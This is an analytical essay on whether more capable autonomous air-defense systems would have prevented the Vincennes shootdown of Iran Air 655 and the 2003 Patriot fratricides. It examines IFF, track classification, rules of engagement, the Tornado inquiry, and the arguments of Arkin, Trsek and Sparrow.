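# Would more capable autonomy have prevented the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns?

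## How an air defense unit decides what an aircraft is

On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all of the roughly 290 people aboard. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. In April 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and some defense analysts blame such errors on human failings under stress and expect a capable machine to avoid them. Critics point out that faulty equipment, software and information contributed to the same shootdowns.

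Who is right depends partly on whether people or software made each judgment. Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, joined the ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles, but in 1988 the crew still had to judge what type of aircraft was approaching. By 2003, Patriot, the Army's mobile air and missile defense system, used software for much more of that identification. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range weapons such as the Scud, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Patriot hit the Tornado while firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 while engaging a supposed ballistic missile.

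### From echo to track

An air defense unit first detects an aircraft as a radar echo. The unit's computer can join successive echoes into a track without human involvement. A track is the system's running record of one object, with its track number, position, height, course and speed.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator aboard the Vincennes could select a track and read its course, speed, altitude, range and bearing from a small readout at his console. The captain and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed a flat map. These screens could display a track's course, speed and an operator-added label of up to 24 characters, but not its altitude in real time. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an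 officer had to check a console readout or hear it from someone who had.

A track of this kind shows little beyond the aircraft's motion. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one, so an airliner and a fighter on the same course could look alike. The crew had to query the aircraft to learn more.

### Question and reply

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified replies with a code. Civil air traffic control tracks airliners the same way. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five modes, or types of question and reply, which can run alone or in parallel. Four of them are relevant to the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

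| IFF mode | Encrypted? | Who can answer | What a reply is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | No | Military aircraft, including all coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 | A sign of a friend, provided the questioner holds the right codes |
| Mode II | No | Military aircraft | A sign of a military aircraft, and sometimes of its type, if intelligence has tied the code to one |
| Mode III | No | Military and civil aircraft | Little by itself, since any aircraft can send it |
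| Mode 4 (Mode IV in some reports) | Yes | Friendly military aircraft with the current keys | Strong evidence of a friend |

The American investigators of 1988 treated only the encrypted mode as decisive, with good reason. Iranian military aircraft had answered in all three unencrypted modes and sometimes followed the commercial air routes across the Gulf, so a civil reply did not prove that an aircraft was civil. An attacker also might not reply at all. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships in April 1988 sent nothing in any mode all day.

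A missing reply is even harder to interpret, because an enemy will usually fail to answer a Mode 4 interrogation, but so will a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* noted that something as simple as a broken transponder could defeat the system, and the British inquiry thought that the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without any warning to its crew. The interrogating unit can also be at fault. The battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it could not have used a correct Mode 1 reply even if the aircraft had sent one. A neutral aircraft may also lack the equipment to reply. Airbus told the 1988 investigators that it had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment.

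On the operator's display all of these come out the same way, as no reply. A calmer operator would see the same blank, and so would a faster computer, because the signal contains nothing that would separate a broken friend from an enemy. Something else has to do that, such as a flight plan, a radio call, another sensor or the way the aircraft behaves. How far silence should count against an aircraft depends on how often friendly equipment fails, and in Iraq Mode 4 performed, in the Defense Science Board's judgment, very poorly. (Its successor is Mode 5, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, lists among the features that a later version of the Patriot software was meant to improve.)

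A reply can mislead too, if the crew attaches it to the wrong aircraft. Aegis automatically interrogated the air tracks around the ship once a minute, in Modes I, II and III and in Mode C, which reports altitude, and filed each reply under the track it belonged to. An operator could also interrogate an aircraft himself through a separate unit, on which he set a "range gate", a window of distance from which the unit would accept replies. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so unless he moved it by hand, he kept receiving replies from the original patch of sky or ground while the aircraft flew away from it. The investigators thought this was the likely reason that an operator aboard the Vincennes reported a military reply from the airliner.

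### What it is and whose it is

The unit must then classify and identify the track, two tasks that everyday speech tends to confuse. Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a missile. Identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A crew can get either one right and the other wrong. An operator who correctly sees an aircraft may still mistake a friendly one for an enemy, while a radar that reports an aircraft as a missile has made a classification error before identification begins.

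Aegis did not judge aircraft type. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, emphasized this in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, calling the decision "still a matter for human judgment". On the Vincennes, the crew decided an aircraft's type by talking to each other. One operator announced what he believed he had seen, others heard him over the ship's internal voice circuits, and somebody put a label on the big screen.

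The computer had a narrow identification rule. It could mark an unknown air track as "assumed enemy" if the track was at least 30 miles away, at 55,000 feet or higher, and moving at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. An airliner climbing to 14,000 feet at about 380 knots is far below the altitude and speed minimums. The label that mattered came from the regional command's standing directives, under which every track that originated in Iran began as "unknown assumed enemy", regardless of what it was or how it flew. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said after the shootdown that he would have this guidance corrected. A computer working under the same order would have applied the same label sooner than the crew did.

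Patriot's software went further by comparing a track's flight profile with programmed criteria and showing the crew a symbol that could already label the track an "anti-radiation missile". It also mixed classifying a track with identifying whose it was. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, "including the lack of an IFF response", so a failure of identification directly affected classification. Classification also affected identification, since a crew that sees an anti-radiation missile coming at its own radar has little reason to ask whose it is. One dead transponder could therefore help cause a friendly aircraft to be both classified as a missile and treated as hostile. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have stopped the process.

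John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot over several decades. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), the radar detects and classifies the object, and people then bring in outside information and context, form a picture of the situation and apply the rules of engagement. They did this in two places: the Engagement Control Station, where a battery's crew sat, and the Information and Coordination Central, where a battalion team oversaw several batteries. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes their work as supervisory control, in which the automated system does the job and a person monitors it and intervenes when it errs.

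That work requires keeping track of everything in the sky, including friendly aircraft. Patriot's design left it to the crews, but it was the task they were least prepared for. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's Tactical Control Officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else had deteriorated.

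### Permission to fire

The rules of engagement govern what a crew may do about a track. In the Gulf in 1988, they required positive identification before anyone declared an aircraft hostile and engaged it, except when the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Crews were to issue warnings and could escalate to locking on with fire-control radar or shooting flares, but the regional orders added, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A captain could therefore fire within the rules at an aircraft that nobody had positively identified if its behavior looked threatening enough. Only he and his tactical action officer could release weapons, and the launch on 3 July began when the captain turned a key.

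Patriot units in Iraq needed Air Force permission to engage, except in self-defense, which included defense against anti-radiation missiles. This exception made the software's classification unusually important, because a crew could engage without permission if the display showed a track as an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage the Tornado.

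In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery then fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile already in flight.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person authorized Safeguard to fight, its computer ran the battle. Patriot works much lower, in crowded air, where classification and identification errors are far more likely, and when the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an engagement, so crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army gained great confidence in it.

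Hawley objects that automatic mode is close to all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence what the system does. One crude control outside the software is the status of the launchers, which can be on standby or ready. A battery in automatic mode cannot fire while all of its launchers are on standby. If a target is already in the system, an order to bring them to ready amounts to an order to shoot, though it may sound like a precaution. This risk of misunderstanding matters in the F/A-18 case.

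In semi-automatic mode, a person must act before the missile launches, but may do so without questioning the symbol on the screen. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. Hawley argues that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

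In debates about robotic weapons, an "autonomous" weapon is one that selects and engages targets by itself. Hawley uses "lethal autonomy" in a similar sense, to mean a system's ability to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. He counts Patriot among the first American tactical systems to have used lethal autonomy in combat.

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown uses "autonomous" in a different sense. It lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors that contributed to the accident, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The phrase is therefore not a finding against machine decision-making, because a battery's links to headquarters don't determine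 whether its crew authorizes every shot or it runs in automatic mode.

The isolation did harm by depriving the crew of information. The board believed the isolation may have contributed to the battery's trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. It also thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

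## The argument made by Ronald Arkin and others

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that lethal robots could one day protect civilians better than soldiers do. He thinks human conduct in war is poor enough that robots could improve on it, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly in battle.

### Six reasons, and which of them matter for air defense

Arkin gives six reasons for his optimism in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot need not protect itself, since a commander can sacrifice it. It can therefore wait to find out whether an approaching stranger is armed, when a soldier may shoot because waiting could kill him. Future robots should also have better sensors than people do, and engineers can build them without the fear and anger that cloud human judgment. They need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which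 people under stress fit new information to a story they already believe and neglect what contradicts it. They can combine more information from more sources before firing, and do so far faster than people can. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could monitor everyone's behavior and report abuses.

Arkin had mainly ground combat in mind, and some of his argument has little to do with air defense. Reporting abuses would not stop a crew from mistaking an airliner for a fighter. The sensors he lists include seismic detectors and through-wall radar, which would not help identify an aircraft miles away. An air defense crew already relies on radar and IFF, so a computer connected to the same instruments would start with the same data.

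The point about self-protection applies only partly to these shootdowns. A commander can accept losing an unmanned launcher, but not a cruiser with its crew aboard or the troops a missile battery defends, so a system guarding those people cannot simply wait to be hit.

The remaining arguments, about fear, scenario fulfillment and speed, apply well to air defense. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a computer can compare many readings in that time. But it can compare only the data it receives, and that battery was isolated and received little from outside.

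Most of Arkin's evidence about human failings concerns deliberate abuse. He relies on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property needlessly. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The report is good evidence that anger makes soldiers cruel, but it doesn't measure how often frightened crews misread radar tracks. Arkin's only example of that is the Vincennes.

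### What Arkin says about the Vincennes

Arkin uses the Vincennes to illustrate scenario fulfillment, and his wording has changed over the years. An early version of his list, which the blog lemonodor quoted in February 2008, calls scenario fulfillment "a factor believed partly contributing" to the loss of the airliner. The 2010 article repeats those words. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, about 2013) makes a stronger claim, that such failings "are believed to have led to" the shootdown. Arkin (2015), a contribution to a debate in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, omits "believed" and "partly" and calls scenario fulfillment "a factor contributing". *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020), a newspaper essay, gives most of the same reasons but mentions neither scenario fulfillment nor the Vincennes.

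Whenever Arkin cites a source for the example, he cites the same 1991 chapter on rules of engagement by the political scientist Scott Sagan, so new evidence does not explain these changes. Arkin did not investigate the shootdown himself, so it is fairest to hold him to his most cautious version, in which scenario fulfillment was one cause among several.

In the essay from about 2013, Arkin lists Patriot as an existing lethal autonomous system, along with anti-tank mines, loitering munitions and Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can find and shoot at incoming targets by itself. He does not present Patriot there as a case of human error that a machine would have avoided. Applying his reasoning to the 2003 shootdowns extends it awkwardly, because if Patriot was already an autonomous weapon, then the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 are part of the record of such weapons. Hawley attributes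 the 2003 shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

Arkin could reasonably answer that Patriot had none of the ethical restraints he wants to build into robots. But then any lives saved would be due to the restraints, which a designer could also add to a weapon that people control.

### Two pilots on real engagements

In *Cutting the Cord* (2014), written at the Air War College, Rob Trsek, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown F-15s, extends Arkin's argument to air combat. He doubts that machines are ready to tell combatants from civilians on foot, but thinks they can tell apart "things" such as tanks, missile launchers and fighters. A fighter pilot often fires at an aircraft 20 or 30 miles away that he has never seen, based on electronic evidence that it is hostile. Much of that evidence consists of numbers and codes, such as heading, speed, height and transponder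 replies, and Trsek argues that a program could check these against the rules of engagement more reliably than a pilot can. Commanders would set the level of confidence the program had to reach before firing.

Trsek applies this idea to two disasters. In April 1994, two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters' transponders were set to the wrong Mode 1 code, and they answered the encrypted Mode 4 query once but not again. The F-15 pilots flew past to identify the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-made. Trsek admits that a machine would have faced the same difficulty, since a Black Hawk with external fuel tanks looks like a Hind with weapons pods. But he expects better optics and a library of images to give it a better chance of identifying the aircraft correctly, and he is nearly certain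 it would not have skipped a required step, as the pilots did when they failed to contact the airborne commander.

Trsek's other case is the Vincennes, whose captain had less than four minutes to decide. He acknowledges that nobody can prove an alternate history or rerun the day with an unmanned aircraft in place of the warship, but he reviews the evidence a program would have had. The aircraft's speed, its altitude and its departure from an airfield with both civil and military traffic fit an airliner and a fighter equally well. Its course toward the ship, the closing distance and its possible identification as an F-14, the fighter that the crew took it for, would have counted as threatening. The lack of targeting radar emissions and the steady climb recorded by Aegis would have counted against a threat. Trsek notes that people tend to dwell on the cues in front of them and overlook missing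 ones. A program can check for the absence of a radar signal as easily as for its presence.

Trsek concludes that a machine might have been more cautious, "depending on" the level of risk its commanders had programmed. A machine programmed not to fire at ambiguous targets would have spared Flight 655 without identifying it as an airliner, but it would also have spared an attacking F-14. A commander might accept that risk with only an unmanned aircraft to lose, but would find it much harder to accept with a ship's crew at stake, soon after an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles. Trsek also assumes that the program would not have treated the airfield as evidence of hostility, although under the standing orders every track from Iran was presumed to be an enemy.

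*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former Navy F/A-18 pilot who became a professor of robotics, discusses the Black Hawk shootdown, for which one investigation counted 130 human errors. The former pilot agrees that time pressure makes people neglect relevant information and that machines could in theory help. Similar reasoning led to automated defenses such as Patriot, since even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to react to a visual cue. But the former pilot adds that the accuracy of those defenses is disputed, and wants proof that a machine performs significantly better than people in similar circumstances before it is allowed to choose moving targets. Machine vision in 2019 fell well short of that standard. One deep learning system misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in unusual positions. The former pilot thinks there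 would be an obligation to use a machine that met the standard.

The same article also describes the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. The GPS-guided bomb hit the coordinates it was given, and a more capable weapon with the same coordinates would have hit the same building.

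### The argument in five steps

The argument is most persuasive when applied to specific events such as the Vincennes shootdown, in which the ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing while some of the crew reported that it was descending. Fear could not have affected the recorded altitudes, and a program that compared each new reading with the last would have registered the climb despite the crew's reports. If such a program had controlled the missiles, the argument goes, the people on Flight 655 would have lived.

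To get from the crew's mistake to that conclusion, one has to accept five premises:

1. A human failing caused the error.
2. A machine would lack that failing.
3. The sensors held enough information to show what the aircraft was and whose it was.
4. The machine would classify and identify the aircraft correctly from that information.
5. Its firing rule would then hold fire.

An investigation that finds that an operator was frightened or misread a display supports only the first premise, that a person made a mistake. A machine's actions in the same situation would depend on its design, the data it received and its orders, which investigators of a human error may have had no reason to examine.

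A program that lacks the human tendency toward scenario fulfillment can still mistake an airliner for an attacker. Suppose it starts with a 90 percent probability, or odds of nine to one, that an aircraft from a certain airfield is hostile, because its orders imply this. It then detects a steady climb, which is three times as likely to come from an airliner as from an attacker. The odds fall to three to one, so the program still assigns a 75 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile. It weighed the new evidence correctly but reached the wrong answer because someone had given it a bad initial estimate.

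The information may also be missing, as when an aircraft gives no IFF reply and nothing else identifies it. Even with adequate data, the machine has to interpret it correctly, and Arkin does not claim that it can do so yet. His 2010 article lists better algorithms for telling targets apart among the "daunting problems remaining".

Accurate identification is not enough to prevent a shootdown either, because a machine may correctly label an aircraft "unknown". Under the 1988 rules, it could still have fired because it counted the aircraft's course toward the ship as a sign of hostile intent.

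Someone who thought each of the five premises 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three. Even if one of them fails, the machine might still have held fire for a poor reason, such as a program that was too cautious. In that case, the aircraft would have survived because of the caution rather than the machine's supposed clear judgment.

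### A machine that warns, one that vetoes and one that decides

"More capable autonomy" could mean three quite different machines.

A machine could warn the people who decide whether to fire, an approach Arkin himself has favored. One aim of *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), his final report on a project for the US Army, was to warn military decision-makers about the ethical consequences of using robotic weapons. In 2015 he suggested advisory systems to help soldiers decide. On the Vincennes, a much simpler warning might have helped, such as a message on the large screens that the aircraft was climbing. The sensor data must contain the information and the computer must interpret it correctly, but the computer needs no rule for when to fire. However, because people still make the decision, a crew affected by scenario fulfillment can explain away a warning as it can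 any other unwelcome fact.

A machine could instead have the power to veto a human's shot. The nearest thing in Arkin's work is the device that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe. It checks a robot's intended attack against a set of constraints. When it has to intervene, it notifies the robot's planning software, which can then look for another plan, and advises the operator of a possible ethical violation. This governor restrains the robot's own shot. Connecting one to a captain's firing key would be a further step, though some people might welcome it. In a survey that Arkin's group ran for the Army project, 59 percent of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. (The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties with a positive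 attitude toward robots.)

An automated veto can only block shots, so its mistakes endanger only the defenders. If it misidentified an attacking fighter as an airliner, the ship would be unable to fire. Its designers would therefore need to know how often it blocked justified shots as well as mistaken ones.

Arkin writes mostly about machines that decide alone. Such a machine could avoid the errors of a frightened crew, but it could also make errors that a crew would have caught, and cases like the Vincennes cannot show how many. Those cases are known because people fired when they should have held back. When a crew waits on a doubtful track and turns out to be right, there is usually no inquiry. Comparing the crew with the machine would require running the machine on those encounters too and counting the aircraft it would have destroyed.

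Evidence that a program is useful for warning a crew may do little to support a system that fires without human approval. Suppose tests show that a program can identify a climbing airliner nine times out of ten. It would be well worth having as a warning system, because a crew that got no warning when it failed would be little worse off than without it. If the same program had sole control of the missiles, it might fire on the tenth airliner. The difference between the two designs also shrinks in practice if, as Hawley fears, poorly trained crews approve whatever recommendation appears on the screen.

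### Arkin's own limits

Arkin proposes less than his critics sometimes suppose. He wrote around 2013 that robots could come to outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily", and he described his laboratory's work as baby steps toward that goal, with a prototype tested only in simulation. In 2015 he proposed using such robots only in narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone. They would work alongside soldiers, and a person could override them. He supported a moratorium until research showed whether the robots could reduce civilian deaths, and in 2020 he added that if they could not, governments should ban them.

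Arkin would also limit robots to high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians. The Persian Gulf in July 1988 fit this condition poorly. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with small boats beneath a route used by scheduled airliners, and a robot used only under Arkin's conditions would arguably not have been there. Iraq in 2003 fits better because it was a war between states, but the aircraft at risk from Patriot were friendly military ones, which a rule designed to keep robots away from civilians would not protect.

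For air defense, the most important of Arkin's restrictions may be the one he stated in 2020, that robots have no inherent right of self-defense. He presents this as an advantage. American rules of engagement, as Trsek points out, begin by affirming that right for people. Self-defense was the ground on which crews fired at both Flight 655 and the Tornado. Applied literally, Arkin's restriction would forbid a machine to fire on that ground, whatever the harm to the defenders.

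### Sparrow's reply

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics and sides with the critics about fighting in cities and counterinsurgency. He argues that identifying legitimate targets in those settings takes an understanding of people and politics that machines lack. For example, a man with a rifle may be a fighter, or he may live where carrying one is a matter of honor. Sparrow also rejects the proposal that an uncertain robot should stop and ask a person. He argues that stopping would give up much of the speed that made the robot attractive, and that if we cannot trust a machine's ethical judgment, we cannot trust it to know when that judgment is unreliable.

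Trsek's confidence threshold has much the same problem, because it guards only against uncertainty that the system detects. It would not stop a mistake made with high confidence, and Patriot's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile may have been one. Engineers can address this in a way that Sparrow's ethical case does not allow, by testing a classifier on known aircraft to see whether its confidence scores match its accuracy. But the results are reliable only to the extent that the test conditions resemble those of the later battle.

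Sparrow concedes much to Arkin where the targets are machines and vehicles. He accepts that in operations against aircraft, warships or tanks in a defined area, autonomous weapons might identify targets very reliably, perhaps more reliably than people. He mainly means distinguishing military objects from civilian ones, which was the problem aboard the Vincennes. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns posed a different problem, because both aircraft were military and on the same side as the battery.

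Sparrow's deeper objection would apply even if autonomous weapons worked. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person, and that sending a robot to kill him expresses disrespect for his humanity. Sparrow admits that this depends partly on what people currently regard as disrespectful, and that this dependence makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics might like. The objection also applies poorly to accidental shootdowns. The passengers on Flight 655 were not enemies, and the crew that killed them saw them only as a symbol on a screen.

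Sparrow also disputes Arkin's standard, and this reply bears more directly on the Vincennes. Arkin argues that we should use robots if they kill fewer civilians than the average soldier does. Sparrow answers that when the danger is a deliberate or negligent attack on civilians, the right standard is arguably perfection. A soldier who wrongfully kills two civilians for every ten enemies cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Anyone who accepts a robot because its total is lower must believe that only the number of dead matters, and many people who think about the ethics of war reject that view.

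This reply is strong for atrocities, which a soldier can choose not to commit, but weaker for honest mistakes. No crew can choose never to misread a screen, and if a human crew and an autonomous system will both sometimes make such mistakes, it seems reasonable to prefer the one that makes fewer. Sparrow could respond that deploying a weapon known to make these mistakes is itself a deliberate act, for which someone must answer. But a navy that deploys human crews also knows that some of them will make mistakes.

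## The RAF Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, March 2003

Patriot's software misclassified Tornado ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew, believing the classification in good faith, shot the aircraft down. This is a problem for anyone who blames such shootdowns on human judgment under stress. But the case is also some of the best evidence for Arkin's view, because the British investigators thought the aircraft would probably have escaped if the crew had waited.

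### The shootdown

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main (pilot) and David Williams (navigator) were flying the second of a pair of Tornados back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence, their ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 IFF before engine start and found it working. When Main and Williams re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, they did their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Main had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reported that they were 16 miles from the base.

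The battery stood near Camp Doha, an American base in Kuwait, mainly to protect the troops there from missiles. It had hit an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, and its crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The operators were watching for more ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track, got no reply and launched a missile in self-defense.

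The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew "launched the missile", which points to a human decision. Hawley's account leaves slightly more doubt. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that Patriot could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that some batteries were already using that mode. But he does not say that this one was, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the Americans as acting on their weapon's recommendation. Most likely, the crew chose to fire because they accepted the machine's label.

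### How the software reached its answer

Patriot compared the track's flight profile with criteria that its programmers had based on many different anti-radiation missiles from around the world. These missiles don't all fly alike, so criteria wide enough to cover them all also cover much other traffic. The British board called the criteria "very broad". ZG710 met them as it started down toward the base. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis that reanalyzes the accident, describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives. On radar, an aircraft landing this way appears as a fast object losing height quickly, much as an attacking missile would.

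The other part of the evidence was the missing IFF reply, and the two parts together were weaker than they seemed. Main was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem, so other aircraft that followed them presumably had a similar flight profile. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic" that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria. If the source was right, the IFF reply was often the only way for Patriot to distinguish a returning friendly aircraft from an incoming missile, and eventually an aircraft would return with a failed transponder.

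The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The British government publicly accepted this. In The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004), the defence minister Ivor Caplin named the "wide classification criteria" among the causes and said that no single one was to blame. US Central Command instead said that a failure in the aircraft's transponder resulted in Patriot misidentifying it, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The transponder failure did contribute, but it only left the aircraft unidentified, and Patriot classified it as a missile because of the wide criteria.

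Hawley reported in 2007 that Patriot's automated engagement logic had already misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests before the war. Developers had not fully corrected the problem in later software, and operator training did not cover it. Users still believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

### Why no reply came

The board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched off the aircraft's IFF, either by accident or on purpose. That left a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit as the most likely cause. The RAF had procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but Main and Williams could not use them without knowing about the fault.

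The transponder may not have been working at any point in the flight. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during its mission. A British unit armed with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, and it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. McCarthy suggests this unit may have had a fault of its own, failed to interrogate the aircraft, or overlooked the missing reply. He also asks why no air controller noticed later that the aircraft was not replying. Someone could have found the fault well before the last minute, while nobody was under pressure to shoot.

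The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. A battalion normally sends these codes to its batteries over a data link. This battery had no link, so its crew would have had to get the codes another way and type them in.

McCarthy regards Mode 1 as a second check that might have made up for the failure of Mode 4. The board said only that the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more probable. Those codes could have saved the aircraft only if the fault was confined to Mode 4. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, Mode 1 would have failed too. The ground crew had tested only Mode 4 before takeoff, so their test did not show whether Mode 1 worked.

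The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended two simple remedies for the aircraft. A control authority should interrogate every aircraft after takeoff and confirm its reply, and the RAF should modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure set off the cockpit warning. That warning is also a simple form of automation. It might have done more for Main and Williams than a more capable missile battery, because it would have alerted them to the IFF failure while they still had time to act.

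### The other causes

The board named eight contributory factors. Besides the classification criteria and the IFF failures in the battery and the aircraft, it found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that Patriot had labeled a missile. Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or false alarms. The battery was also isolated, without its communications equipment. Planners had written the return procedures without considering the Patriot batteries' positions and range, and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

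A British coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and blamed a series of "glaring failures", according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*. BBC News reported from the inquest in October 2006 that he criticized the decision to put an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path and found its crew inadequately trained. The board had described the same crew as fully trained. Both may be right, because a crew can complete a course that does not prepare it for the job.

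### A machine in the crew's place

The board's eight factors include neither panic nor a misread display, the human failings usually cited in arguments for autonomy. The operators read the symbol correctly and followed the rules for the kind of missile it represented. Central Command's investigators found no negligence.

Most of the human failures happened before the engagement and away from the battery. People had chosen criteria that were too broad, planned the return route without regard to Patriot and installed an IFF system that could fail without warning. A machine replacing the battery's crew would have been subject to the same decisions. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in buying weapons and developing their software lead to military accidents, uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases.

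The operators' own failing was that they trusted the system's classification. A machine would avoid this failing only if it could check the classification independently. A program that replaced the crew and read the classification, confirmed that there was no IFF reply and applied the rules of engagement would also have fired, probably sooner. Patriot's automatic mode already worked much like this.

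So more capable autonomy could have prevented the shootdown only with a better classifier than Patriot's, or with better information. The battery had the track's position, course, speed and height, and had received no reply to its IFF interrogation. More information was available elsewhere. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, air traffic control had cleared ZG710 to land, and the other Tornado of the pair had a working IFF.

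If the other Tornado was within range of the battery's interrogator, the battery could have received its replies without help from headquarters. A program that compared the two tracks might then have flagged the missile classification as doubtful, since an enemy missile was unlikely to be flying with a friendly aircraft toward a friendly base. The operators might have doubted it too if someone had told them to expect a pair of aircraft.

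A working data link would have given the crew more information. McCarthy notes that it normally supplies a battery with identifications from outside sources, such as airborne radar aircraft. It could also have shown whether any Iraqi aircraft was in the air to launch an anti-radiation missile, since those missiles usually come from aircraft. The crew had a radio relay instead, but McCarthy thinks it was too slow for them to ask headquarters about a single track and get an answer in time.

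All of this information would have helped a human crew as much as a computer. A computer could have combined it faster, but only if its designers had let a flight plan or a friendly aircraft flying alongside outweigh a missing IFF reply. The designers of the Patriot system used in 2003 had it treat a missing reply as evidence that a target was a missile.

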